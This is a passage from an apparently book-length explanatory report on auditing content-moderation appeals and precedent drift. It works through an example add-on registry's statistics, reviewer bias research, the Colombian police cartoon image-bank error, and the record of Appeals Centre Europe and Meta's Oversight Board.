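**Version.** The registry gives the new rule a number and a start date, and stores it with the model version, threshold and case library used in testing. If something goes wrong, the registry can restore an earlier combination in full. Restoring only the earlier rule could create a combination that nobody has tested.

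**Reopening earlier rejections.** The new rule would have admitted 43 of last month's rejected add-ons. If other months are similar and the registry keeps rejected files for six months, it has about 260 to reconsider, many from authors who never appealed. A person should check each one before admitting it, because roughly one in 43 still breaks the rules. At 30 a day, one reviewer could check them all in about nine working days.

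The registry then writes to the authors whose add-ons pass and offers to admit the original version. Some will already have deleted the harmless line and resubmitted, and others will have given up on the add-on. In the replay, the new rule also rejected three add-ons a month that the old one had admitted. One of the three complies, so removing such add-ons automatically would wrongly remove some that comply. Each author should get a notice and the chance to appeal.

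## How rules drift and how to audit precedent

The release procedure in the previous section handles changes a registry makes on purpose. Rules can also drift, meaning that what they admit or reject in practice changes without anyone deciding it should. Drift is hard to see in the figures an operator already collects, because each ruling looks reasonable by itself and the totals may even improve.

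### Appeals by rejected authors push one way

Each month the example registry's reviewers grant 35 appeals that they should refuse. Suppose the registry applies each of those rulings to ten similar add-ons, whether through a precedent, a case library or retraining. It then wrongly admits 350 add-ons, and none of their authors appeals.

Reviewers also refuse 50 appeals a month that they should grant. If those refusals were applied in the same way, they would wrongly keep out 500 add-ons, which is the larger number. But if half of the authors affected appealed, as half do now, reviewers would get 250 chances to notice the mistake. After a few years, most of the uncorrected mistakes will therefore be loose ones, which admit add-ons that should be kept out, even if reviewers make both kinds equally often.

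The sign of this drift is that rejections and appeals fall while a larger share of admitted add-ons break the rules. Only an audit can detect that increase.

### Judging violations as they become rarer

Reviewers' own standards can shift too. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments in which people judged a long series of items while one kind of item became rarer or, in one case, more common. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. They began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a steady mix did not change.

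The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

The experiment closest to an appeals queue had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. In one group, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. Similarly, if a better classifier deterred most attackers, the registry's reviewers might start to treat clumsy but harmless code as malicious.

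Others have reproduced the basic result, but it depends on the setting. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two experiments that replicated the shift with colors. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, replicated it with 51 people online, but only when nobody told them whether their answers were right. With feedback after every answer, the same people shifted the other way, calling fewer dots blue as blue became rare. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had done the version with feedback first did not show the original shift.

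Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research on body size that found the effect in judgments of women but not of men. They also trained a small neural network on a changing mix of two categories. It favored the common category and recognized only 61% of the rare items in a test that contained few of them. The network was far simpler than a modern classifier, but the result is a reason not to assume that software and people drift in the same direction.

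Reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right will therefore tend to widen the category of violations, and those who get constant feedback may narrow it. A wider category makes the rules stricter, which can offset the loosening that comes from appeals. The rejection rate might then stay flat while both kinds of error increase. A registry can detect this drift only by showing reviewers the same borderline add-ons again and checking whether their answers change.

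### Early rulings that later reviewers copy

*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models appeals courts that each have some private information about how a supreme court would read the law, and that also see other appeals courts' decisions. As decisions accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information. The paper's example is a provision of US law that six appeals courts upheld before the Supreme Court struck it down. A wrong consensus can last because higher courts seldom review questions on which lower courts agree.

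A simplified version shows how few rulings it takes. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of reading an unclear rule correctly, gives every earlier ruling as much weight as their own reading, and follows their own reading in a tie. If the first two rulings agree, a third reviewer who disagrees is outnumbered two to one and copies them, and so does everyone afterward. The first two rulings are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they split, they cancel out and the next two reviewers start afresh. The registry therefore settles on the wrong reading in

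0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%

of such questions. If 21 reviewers had each decided without seeing the others' rulings, the majority would have been wrong only about 3% of the time.

Real reviewers are probably more stubborn than those in the model, which is theoretical and doesn't measure how courts behave. But it shows a weakness in the earlier suggestion that a ruling should start as advisory and become binding once reviewers have applied it to a variety of cases. Twenty applications of a ruling may reflect only one independent opinion, because the later nineteen may have copied the first.

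Two signs indicate that reviewers are copying earlier rulings. They cite those rulings in their written reasons without discussing the rule or the facts, and their provisional decisions often differ from their final ones. The second sign can be detected only if reviewers record a provisional decision before they look up precedents. The registry could require this in a random tenth of cases to avoid slowing down all of them.

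### Exceptions and rehearsed arguments

Exceptions don't bind later reviewers, but enough of them can still change a rule. Suppose reviewers grant ten authors a month the same grace period that the volunteer with the clinics received. If every grace period ends on time, about ten are in force at any moment. If reviewers renew each one when it runs out, 120 are in force after a year, and the ban on outside code has become optional for anyone who asks. The registry should track how many exceptions are in force under each rule and how many of them are renewals. A rise in new exceptions may just reflect more hardship, but a large number of renewals means that the rule has changed.

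Authors also learn which arguments win. After the registry ruled that line 212 was harmless because it could never run, other authors would say the same about their own code. Suppose 40 authors a month make this claim, and it is true for 36 of them. Then someone posts the winning wording on a developer forum, and 200 authors a month make the claim, but it is true for only 60. If reviewers accepted the claim without checking, wrongful admissions would rise from 4 a month to 140.

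Repetition may even make a claim more convincing. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found in experiments that professional content moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. A claim about code is easier to check than a headline, so the registry can guard against this effect by asking for proof, such as a build file that the reviewer can run.

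The signs of this problem are a sudden rise in similarly worded appeals and, when someone checks the files, a falling share in which the claim is true. The overturn rate won't show it, because reviewers who believe the argument keep granting the appeals.

### When the same rulings train and test the classifier

Of the registry's 1,200 rulings a month, 85 are wrong. Suppose the registry tests two new classifiers against these rulings. One classifies every add-on correctly, so it doesn't match the 85 wrong rulings and scores 93%. The other reproduces all the reviewers' decisions, including the mistakes, and scores 100%, so the registry would choose it even though it is the worse classifier.

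Keeping some rulings out of training doesn't solve this if the same reviewers decided those cases with the same misunderstanding. The sign of this problem is that the classifier increasingly agrees with the reviewers but gets no better on cases that other people decided carefully.

A field experiment on medical images shows errors passing from people to a model in this way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues had 290 users of a labeling platform look for blasts, a type of cancerous cell, in images of white blood cells (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). In one of the four groups, which gave yes-or-no answers and saw few blasts among the practice images, the combined labels missed 28% of the blasts. Models trained on those labels missed 24%. The researchers could measure these misses only because specialists had already established the right answers.

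### The Colombian police cartoon

A mistake in a match list can spread faster than any of these, because no reviewer has to apply it. Meta's Media Matching Service banks are lists of images that people have judged to break a rule. Software turns each image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and can then find and remove copies across Facebook and Instagram.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke no rule, but a reviewer had mistakenly added it to an image bank for criminal organizations. Meta's system took it down in January 2022, 16 months after the user posted it. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters such a bank, but this evidently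 wasn't enough to prevent the mistake.

The user appealed and lost. Meta now said that the cartoon broke a different rule, on inciting violence, which was also wrong. Yet according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), users appealed 215 removals of the image and won 210 times, a success rate of 98%. The image still stayed in the bank, so the system could go on removing it. Meta's engineers received an automatic alert about the removals and successful appeals at around the time the user's post came down, but nobody had acted on it when the Board asked about the case a month later. Meta corrected the bank, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties only after the Board asked. Meta barred the Board from publishing the number of posts it had removed.

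The Board, whose recommendations don't bind Meta, asked the company to re-examine banked images that attract many appeals, many of them successful. It also asked Meta to set a time limit for removing wrongly banked images and to publish error rates for each policy.

Meta agreed to the first request in part. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta said it would make the change gradually because different teams run the banks. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals. Time limits would differ from bank to bank, though for some established banks, staff already pulled out items with many appeals within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they would confuse people without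 more context, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether the circuit breakers work.

A registry can calculate the threshold for its own circuit breaker. Suppose it pauses an entry in a match list if at least three of the first five appeals succeed. If reviewers make mistakes independently and at their usual rates, this rule will pause a wrong entry 99% of the time and a correct one about once in 900 times. It would almost certainly have taken the Colombian image out of the bank after five appeals instead of 215. As with a suspended rule, a person should check any malware matches during the pause.

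This error came to light because it led to posts being removed and people complained. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of harmless content, which stop its systems from removing copies by mistake. If a harmful image were added to one of these banks, copies of it would stay up everywhere, and there would be no removal to appeal.

### Choosing what to sample

The registry can find silent mistakes like that only through an audit. The monthly samples described under retraining, 440 rejections that nobody appealed and 900 admitted add-ons, are a good starting point. They estimate how often the registry is wrong overall, but they are slow to detect drift. Even if all 350 wrongly admitted add-ons from the first example arrived in one month, the share of bad add-ons among those admitted would rise only from 1% to about 1.4%. Auditors would expect to find 12 in their sample instead of 9, a difference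 that could easily be due to chance.

The registry should therefore also sample decisions that rely on past rulings. If it applied each of a month's 485 reversals to ten add-ons, 4,850 admissions would depend on those reversals, and 350 of them, or 7%, would be wrong. A random sample of 300 would include about 22 wrongly admitted add-ons, too many to overlook. To allow this sampling, the system has to record which precedent or library case influenced each decision.

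A sample of 300 is also a convenient size for a clean result. If a share *r* of all the decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If auditors find nothing wrong, the registry can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The shortcut is to divide three by the sample size, so putting the rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. Each error that auditors find raises the limit:

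| Errors in a sample of 300 | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The limit applies only to the whole group the sample came from. If ten of the 300 cases involved rule 12, and all ten were correct, the error rate under rule 12 could still be as high as 26%. The registry should audit its most dangerous rules separately and can audit the others in rotation.

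### Auditors who miss rare violations

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every error they review, which is doubtful when errors are rare. Epping and colleagues reanalyzed a laboratory study in which students classified similar cell images without feedback. When 10% of the images showed blasts, students missed 51% of the blasts, even though they knew the percentage. Taking a majority vote of seven people made the result worse, because most of them made the same mistake.

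This seems to contradict Levari and colleagues, whose participants applied a category more broadly as examples of it became rare. The students had practiced with feedback and knew how common blasts were, which may explain some of the difference. An auditor who looks through 900 admitted add-ons to find nine bad ones could also miss some of them. If auditors missed half of the violations, finding none in a sample of 300 would show only that the violation rate was below about 2%.

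To measure what auditors miss, the registry can mix add-ons with known violations into the sample. If auditors catch 80 of 100 planted violations, and real ones are about as hard to spot, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. The planted cases may also make auditors more alert. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, 20% of the unlabeled images always showed blasts, but the share varied among the images on which participants received feedback. When that share was 20%, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabeled images. When it was half, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. In an audit, missing fewer violations is worth the extra false alarms, because a second person can check every add-on that an auditor flags.

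### Deciding old precedents again

Sampling recent decisions shows whether the registry applies its precedents correctly, but not whether the precedents were right. To check that, a reviewer has to decide the original case again without knowing the result. The registry gives the reviewer the original file, the author's argument and the rule as it stood at the time, but not the ruling or anything that cites it. Ideally, the registry mixes the case in with ordinary appeals so that the reviewer doesn't know it is a test.

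Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar check on a sample of granted appeals, to find what share of reversals didn't correct a real error. The registry should run this check separately for each major rule.

The second reviewer can make mistakes too, so a different answer doesn't prove the precedent wrong. Suppose two of the registry's 200 precedents are wrong and a single reviewer decides each case again. At the usual error rates, the reviewer would probably disagree with both of the wrong ones but also with about 15 of the sound ones. A panel of three, voting independently, would disagree with only about four sound ones. The group that designates precedents could then look closely at about six cases instead of 17.

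The panel should also decide each case under the current rule. If the answer was right under the old wording but is wrong under the new one, the precedent is outdated. If the wording hasn't changed but reviewers now consistently reach another answer, their interpretation has drifted.

### A fixed test set, expiry dates and a log

Old precedents can be easy to recognize, so the registry also needs a fixed test set that nobody uses for training or cites in rulings. It might contain 200 add-ons, about half of them borderline, with answers that a careful panel has agreed on. Every quarter, reviewers and the classifier judge the same add-ons again. Because the add-ons don't change, any change in the answers has to come from the reviewers or the classifier.

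The direction of the changes is more informative than the score. Suppose 18 answers differ from last quarter's, and 15 of them changed from admit to reject. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. Reviewers have almost certainly become stricter, even if the new answers match the panel's as often as the old ones did.

The registry should keep the test set secret from authors, and spread the cases among reviewers so that they don't memorize the answers. It can add new cases each year to cover new kinds of add-on, but should report their results separately from the original 200. When the panel deliberately changes a rule, it has to update the affected answers and note why. Otherwise the change will look like drift in the next test.

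An expiry date ensures that someone reviews a precedent even if no one complains about it. If each of the 200 precedents lasts two years, about two come up for renewal each week. At 20 minutes a case, a panel of three would spend only two person-hours a week on them. If a precedent expires before the panel reviews it, it should become advisory rather than disappear, because authors may have relied on it. Entries in match lists need shorter terms because software applies them without human review. But an entry for known malware should stay active until a person has checked it, or attackers could wait for it to expire and resubmit the same file.

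When the registry overrules a precedent, it should log what was wrong, how it found the error, how many decisions had relied on the precedent, and whether it reopened those decisions. The registry can also use the log to check whether it is missing one kind of error. If 30 overrulings in a year loosened the rules and two tightened them, and nearly all 32 began with an appeal, the registry is probably not looking hard enough for wrongful admissions.

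### Who should do the auditing

The people who decide appeals shouldn't choose the audit sample or grade it, since they would be judging their own decisions. Auditors should report to a different manager, and their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the error rate they find.

But separate management is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the people who measure a moderation system usually share its rulebook, training and tools, so they may also make the same mistakes. The registry could have an outsider, such as a security researcher or a reviewer from another registry, judge some of the cases using only the published rules. Some disagreements will come from the outsider's inexperience, but others will show that the staff's understanding of a rule differs from its published wording.

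### Evidence from two US agencies

The best test of whether this kind of review improves decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, a full-time team of attorneys at the Board reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. When the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

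Because the selection was random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases should have come from the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts, or on how often the courts reversed decisions or remanded them (sent them back to be decided again). One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office.

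The problem may have been the program's goals. It was supposed to measure the Board's accuracy as well as reduce remands, and Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that meeting the accuracy target worked against correcting errors. The more drafts the reviewers called wrong, the less accurate the Board would appear. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the program to reassure Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy.

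The Board reported that 94% of its 2018 decisions were free of legal error, in a year when it decided 62% more cases than the year before. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, disputes that figure. A later review by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found shortcomings in how the Board calculated its accuracy rate.

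This is strong evidence that checking individual drafts did not improve them enough for the courts to notice. It can't rule out a benefit that reached every case equally, such as judges taking more care because the team might check any draft. The study also didn't test whether an agency can do better by looking for patterns across cases and changing its rules or training.

The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, which reviews decisions on disability benefits, tried something closer to that. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the agency analyzed data from many points in the process, and credits this work with significant improvements in quality and consistency. The analysis also showed where the agency and the federal courts read the same policies differently, which the paper says helped inform discussions about drafting policy. A registry would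 learn where its own rules are read differently by comparing its reviewers' rulings with those of outside auditors.

Gerald Ray, a senior official in the office that ran the Council's work, used performance data to train its 600 analysts, according to Government Executive's *Making a Case for Numbers* (2015). His approach came partly from a conversation with Daniel Kahneman, recounted in the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Gerald Ray, Social Security Administration*. Kahneman told him that expertise requires a stable process, immersion in it, and feedback, and that people start to diverge without feedback.

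The two agencies' results are compatible, but the evidence from the veterans' study is stronger. That study used random selection and was partly the work of a former insider who found that his own office's program had failed. The Social Security account comes partly from the official in charge, and without a comparison group it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the data. A registry can still reasonably prefer Social Security's approach, since a misread rule affects far more cases than an auditor can correct by hand.

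A registry can also test whether its audit improves decisions, with little extra work. For rules where delay does no serious harm, it could choose half at random, give reviewers and rule writers the audit findings on those rules immediately, and hold back the findings on the rest for three months. If new samples then show no fewer errors under the first half than under the second, the audit is not improving decisions, and the registry should change how it uses the findings.

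## How social media platforms handle appeals

Social media platforms receive far more appeals than the agencies in the previous section. In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture in which blurring hid both nipples, in line with Meta's rules.

A user whose post Facebook removes can ask Meta to review the decision. Users in the EU can also go to an outside dispute settlement body, as the photographer did. Some cases reach the Oversight Board.

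| | Meta's own appeal | Outside settlement body | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Meta's software and staff | The body's own reviewers | Board members from outside Meta |
| What they see | The post and any context the user adds | The user's complaint, and the post if the platform sends it or it is still online | The post, any statement from the user, Meta's answers to questions, and public comments |
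| Does the result bind Meta? | It is Meta's own decision | No | Yes, for the post in question |
| Does it reach the rules? | Seldom in a way outsiders can see | Only indirectly | Through recommendations that Meta can decline |

### Meta's own appeal

Since 2024 Meta has told users which policy it says a removed post broke. Users can also add context when they appeal. Both changes followed recommendations from the Oversight Board, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hateful conduct, and 80% of the people who appealed added context.

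That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's later finding that users did not seem able to explain their appeals. Perhaps adding context mostly meant picking a category such as satire, which is what the Board had asked for. A category would not have helped the photographer much, because the useful information for a reviewer was that the nipples were blurred.

A user accused of breaking a less serious rule for the first time can either appeal or avoid the strike by taking the short course described in the opening section. In the three months from January 2025, more than 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users opened the notice that offers this choice, and nearly 3 million of them started the course. The offer is good for people who broke the rule, but a user who did nothing wrong may take the course because it seems easier than appealing, and then nobody rules on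 the removal.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person reads an appeal. When the Oversight Board asked for comments on account bans, many users said their appeals were rejected within moments, with no sign of a human. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) calls these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment, but more than 750 comments met the Board's terms.

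A successful appeal restores the post, but its effect on later decisions is mostly invisible. Meta's image-matching banks are the exception. After the Colombian cartoon case, Meta introduced a mechanism that detects spikes in matches with harmless content, so that the company can delete the faulty entry. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes more advanced AI systems for enforcing the rules, but does not explain whether Meta uses appeal rulings to train them.

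### The photograph at Appeals Centre Europe

The photographer took the case to Appeals Centre Europe, a certified settlement body that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes the procedure. A user fills in a free online form, and staff check that the dispute is in scope. Disputes about hacked accounts, copyright and allegations of illegal content are out of scope. Staff then ask the platform for the post and decide, with reference to human rights, whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions.

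The reviewers found that Meta had not followed its nudity policy and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta restored it in March 2026. Decisions take 65 days on average, which is acceptable for a portfolio but too slow for a picture advertising an exhibition the following week.

Meta could also have refused to carry out the decision, because platforms only have to engage with settlement bodies in good faith. Platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried out these bodies' decisions.

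### Rulings on the merits and rulings by default

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year. About 12,400 were eligible, and it had decided more than 10,200 of them by the end of March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

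If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default. A default decision is not evidence of a moderation mistake, because the Centre has not seen the post. Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the Centre reviewed the post.

Default decisions probably also explain most of the rise in settlement bodies' overturn rate across the EU, from 52% in the first half of 2025 to 85.5% in the second. According to the European Commission, the first figure comes from a small caseload of just over 1,800 disputes. Appeals Centre Europe only started accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and those are the cases in which platforms most often send nothing.

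Suspended users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests. Over 5,000 were in scope, but platforms supplied the content needed for review in fewer than 150 of them. The centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some reply that they can't find the post, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. Others send the text of the user's profile, or argue that the law on settlement bodies doesn't cover bans for repeated violations. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

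Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review, compared with 52% for removed posts. Suspensions may be more accurate than removals, but the platform also controls which files the centre receives, and it may find it easiest to produce evidence for bans that are easy to defend. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the platform influences which cases can be reviewed.

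Thousands of users have won their appeals by default because the platform never sent the files, but the platform can ignore these rulings. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users who understandably feel let down by the process.

### Complaints about content left up

Settlement bodies also hear from people who want a platform to take content down, so they can catch some of the wrongful admissions that authors never appeal. Because the content is still online, reviewers can follow the link if the platform doesn't cooperate. Partly for this reason, more than 2,100 of the roughly 2,900 decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made on the merits were about content left up.

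It disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. It overturned 70% of about 1,400 decisions on posts that users had reported as hate speech, ranging from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

Three organizations that focus on hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes over content left up that Appeals Centre Europe could review. They presumably chose posts that they thought clearly broke the rules, so platforms do not necessarily get 70% of hate speech reports wrong. The groups' results are more useful for showing where enforcement is weak. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, mostly over posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all.

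Winning an appeal rarely got a post removed. Appeals Centre Europe sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organizations' cases, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The platforms rejected the others or did not respond. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, the Centre reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram and ruled against Meta on all of them, but several stayed up.

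The platforms object partly on grounds of jurisdiction. YouTube maintains that the Digital Services Act does not cover comments. A network of settlement bodies had asked TikTok to tell users more clearly about such bodies, and TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to make changes by the end of the year. It did not answer when the network followed up in December.

Appeals Centre Europe makes no general observations on policy in its decisions, so they can affect platforms' rules only indirectly. In March 2026, the European Commission and the board of national regulators invited it to contribute to a report on systemic risks, meaning harms that arise from how a whole service works, and it sent examples from the three organizations. The Act lists carrying out settlement bodies' decisions as one way for platforms to reduce such risks. That gives regulators a reason to ask why platforms ignore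 so many of these decisions, but Appeals Centre Europe names no rule that a platform has changed as a result.

### The Oversight Board's power over one post

If Meta had rejected an internal appeal, the photographer could have tried the Oversight Board, but the Board would have been very unlikely to hear the case. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), it prioritizes cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate, or raise important questions about Meta's policies. A case about one blurred photograph might qualify if Meta were removing thousands like it.

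Oversight Board members learn much more about a case than a moderator working through a queue, because they can question Meta, invite public comments and consult experts. Their decision on whether the post stays up is binding. Under the Board's charter, Meta also considers whether it can technically and operationally apply the decision to identical posts in a similar context. Context matters because a caption can turn a news photograph into a threat.

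Of the Oversight Board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board issues these when Meta changes its mind about a post after the Board has selected the case, so Meta recognized these 31 mistakes only after an outside body had taken them up.

Meta funds the Board through a trust and can't take back money over a decision it dislikes, though it could decline to provide more. In May 2026 it agreed to fund the Board through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

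### The June 2026 decision on an account ban

The Board can't hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, although it has received many complaints from them since 2020. It first ruled on a permanent ban in June 2026, after Meta referred the case as a pilot.

An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers published two posts showing a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta acted on the posts only after she complained to employees she knew. Meta then banned the account, though it had not quite reached the number of strikes that would have led to an automatic ban. The Oversight Board upheld the ban because of the threats.

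To reach that result, it used its earlier decisions much as Horty's model of precedent would suggest. It followed a case about a human rights defender in Peru, in which it had approved the removal of a visual threat. It distinguished cases about Japan's prime minister and an Iranian protest slogan because the threats in those cases were figurative, and nothing suggested that the bullseyes were figurative too. In two other cases, about Donald Trump and Cambodia's prime minister, it had warned against using public interest to excuse politicians' threats, and a private user had an even weaker claim to that excuse.

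The Board's charter makes earlier decisions highly persuasive when the facts and policies are similar, so they are more like the US patent board's informative decisions than its binding ones. Only a decision's full text carries this weight. A note under this decision's summary says that case summaries "do not have precedential value", which is sensible because the summary leaves out all the comparisons with earlier cases.

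The Board stressed that it was not endorsing Meta's general approach to bans. It found, for example, that one of Meta's pages listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another listed it after ten. Meta's only intermediate penalty on Instagram was to stop people from broadcasting live. Meta had imposed this on the account ten times, but the abuse continued.

The decision sets out principles for Meta and other platforms. Platforms should tell banned users which rule they broke, and users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal after losing access. Platforms should also disclose how automation contributed to the ban and whether a government requested it. Users should be able to explain their appeal in writing.

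The Oversight Board said that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. It wants platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account. This would not give every appeal a human reviewer, and it leaves open who decides which cases are borderline. If the classifier decides, human reviewers will never see the mistakes it made with high confidence.

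Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board made no formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer within 60 days. The Board expects to make some in later account cases. On December 2, 2026, it announced another account case, about an Instagram user whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. Meta referred this case too, and the Board says the user never appealed. People who want to contest a ban still can't bring it to the Board, and if they go to Appeals Centre Europe, the Centre rarely receives their files.

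### Recommendations and who checks them

The Board's main influence on the rules comes from the recommendations in its decisions and in its opinions on general policy. Meta must respond to each one publicly but doesn't have to follow it. The Board had made 317 by August 18, 2025, and the Oversight Board reported their status on that date:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
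| Published information shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 |

These add up to 315, so two are unaccounted for. The report's headline figure of 74% includes recommendations that are complete, in progress or, according to Meta, work it already does. Published information confirms that Meta fully carried out only 19% and partly carried out another 15%. In its five-year review, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations, but its table supports that only if recommendations still in progress count as implemented.

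Meta gives a third figure, saying it has committed to carry out 80% of 326 recommendations or to explore whether it can. This figure counts promises to explore, a much lower standard than proof that Meta carried out a recommendation.

The Board's figures come from its own data team, which asks Meta for evidence. Meta also grades its own compliance, sometimes generously. In one case, the Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used an older data tool, CrowdTangle, access to its replacement within three weeks. To show it had done so, Meta had to provide a complete list of those researchers, with at least 75% admitted on time. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy. It instead described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation "complete".

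Meta also marked as "complete" a request to publish the number of account restrictions by region and country, although the reports it cited cover only the EU. It labels both this recommendation and the previous one as implemented "in part", so "complete" seems to mean that Meta has finished working on them. Anyone who counts completed recommendations without reading that label will overestimate how much has changed. The Board's count is better to use, but the Board also has an interest in showing that its work matters.

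### Cases that changed a rule or a classifier

Some rulings led to documented changes. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta removed a post with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". The slogan can mean "death to Khamenei", but protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". The Oversight Board ruled that the slogan was political rhetoric, and Meta agreed to allow it in the context of the protests. Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, according to the Board.

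In another ruling, from 2021, the Board found that Meta's systems were wrongly removing posts about breast cancer symptoms because they missed the words written over the images. Meta responded with a new classifier for health content. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent human reviewers an additional 1,000 posts that Meta would otherwise have removed without review. That is a tiny number for Instagram, but it counts automated decisions that changed as a result of the ruling.

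The evidence is weaker for the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". In a general policy opinion, rather than a ruling on an appeal, the Oversight Board advised Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the word about people on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, after the change, and found that daily posts with the word rose by 19.5% in a sample of widely viewed posts. But events in the Middle East could have changed how often people used the word, and we can't tell from a count of posts whether Meta now leaves up the right ones.

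According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company now gives more specific notices when it removes content after a government report. Over a year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

In other cases, public information doesn't show whether a ruling changed how Meta reviews posts. The Board asked Meta to publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rule on violence, and Meta has not done so. Meta has also only partly explained the confidence level a classifier must reach before it removes a post without human review. Appeals Centre Europe reports that Meta restored the Czech photograph, but does not say whether Meta corrected the cause of the removal.

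### Individual appeals in a system of this size

An obvious criticism is that individual appeals can't govern systems that make so many decisions. Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. As a measure of accuracy, this is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of those items were never candidates for removal. It also allows for a great many mistakes, since 0.1% of every 100 billion items is 100 million. Even a hundredth of that would be a million mistakes in three months, while the Board made 65 decisions in all of 2024.

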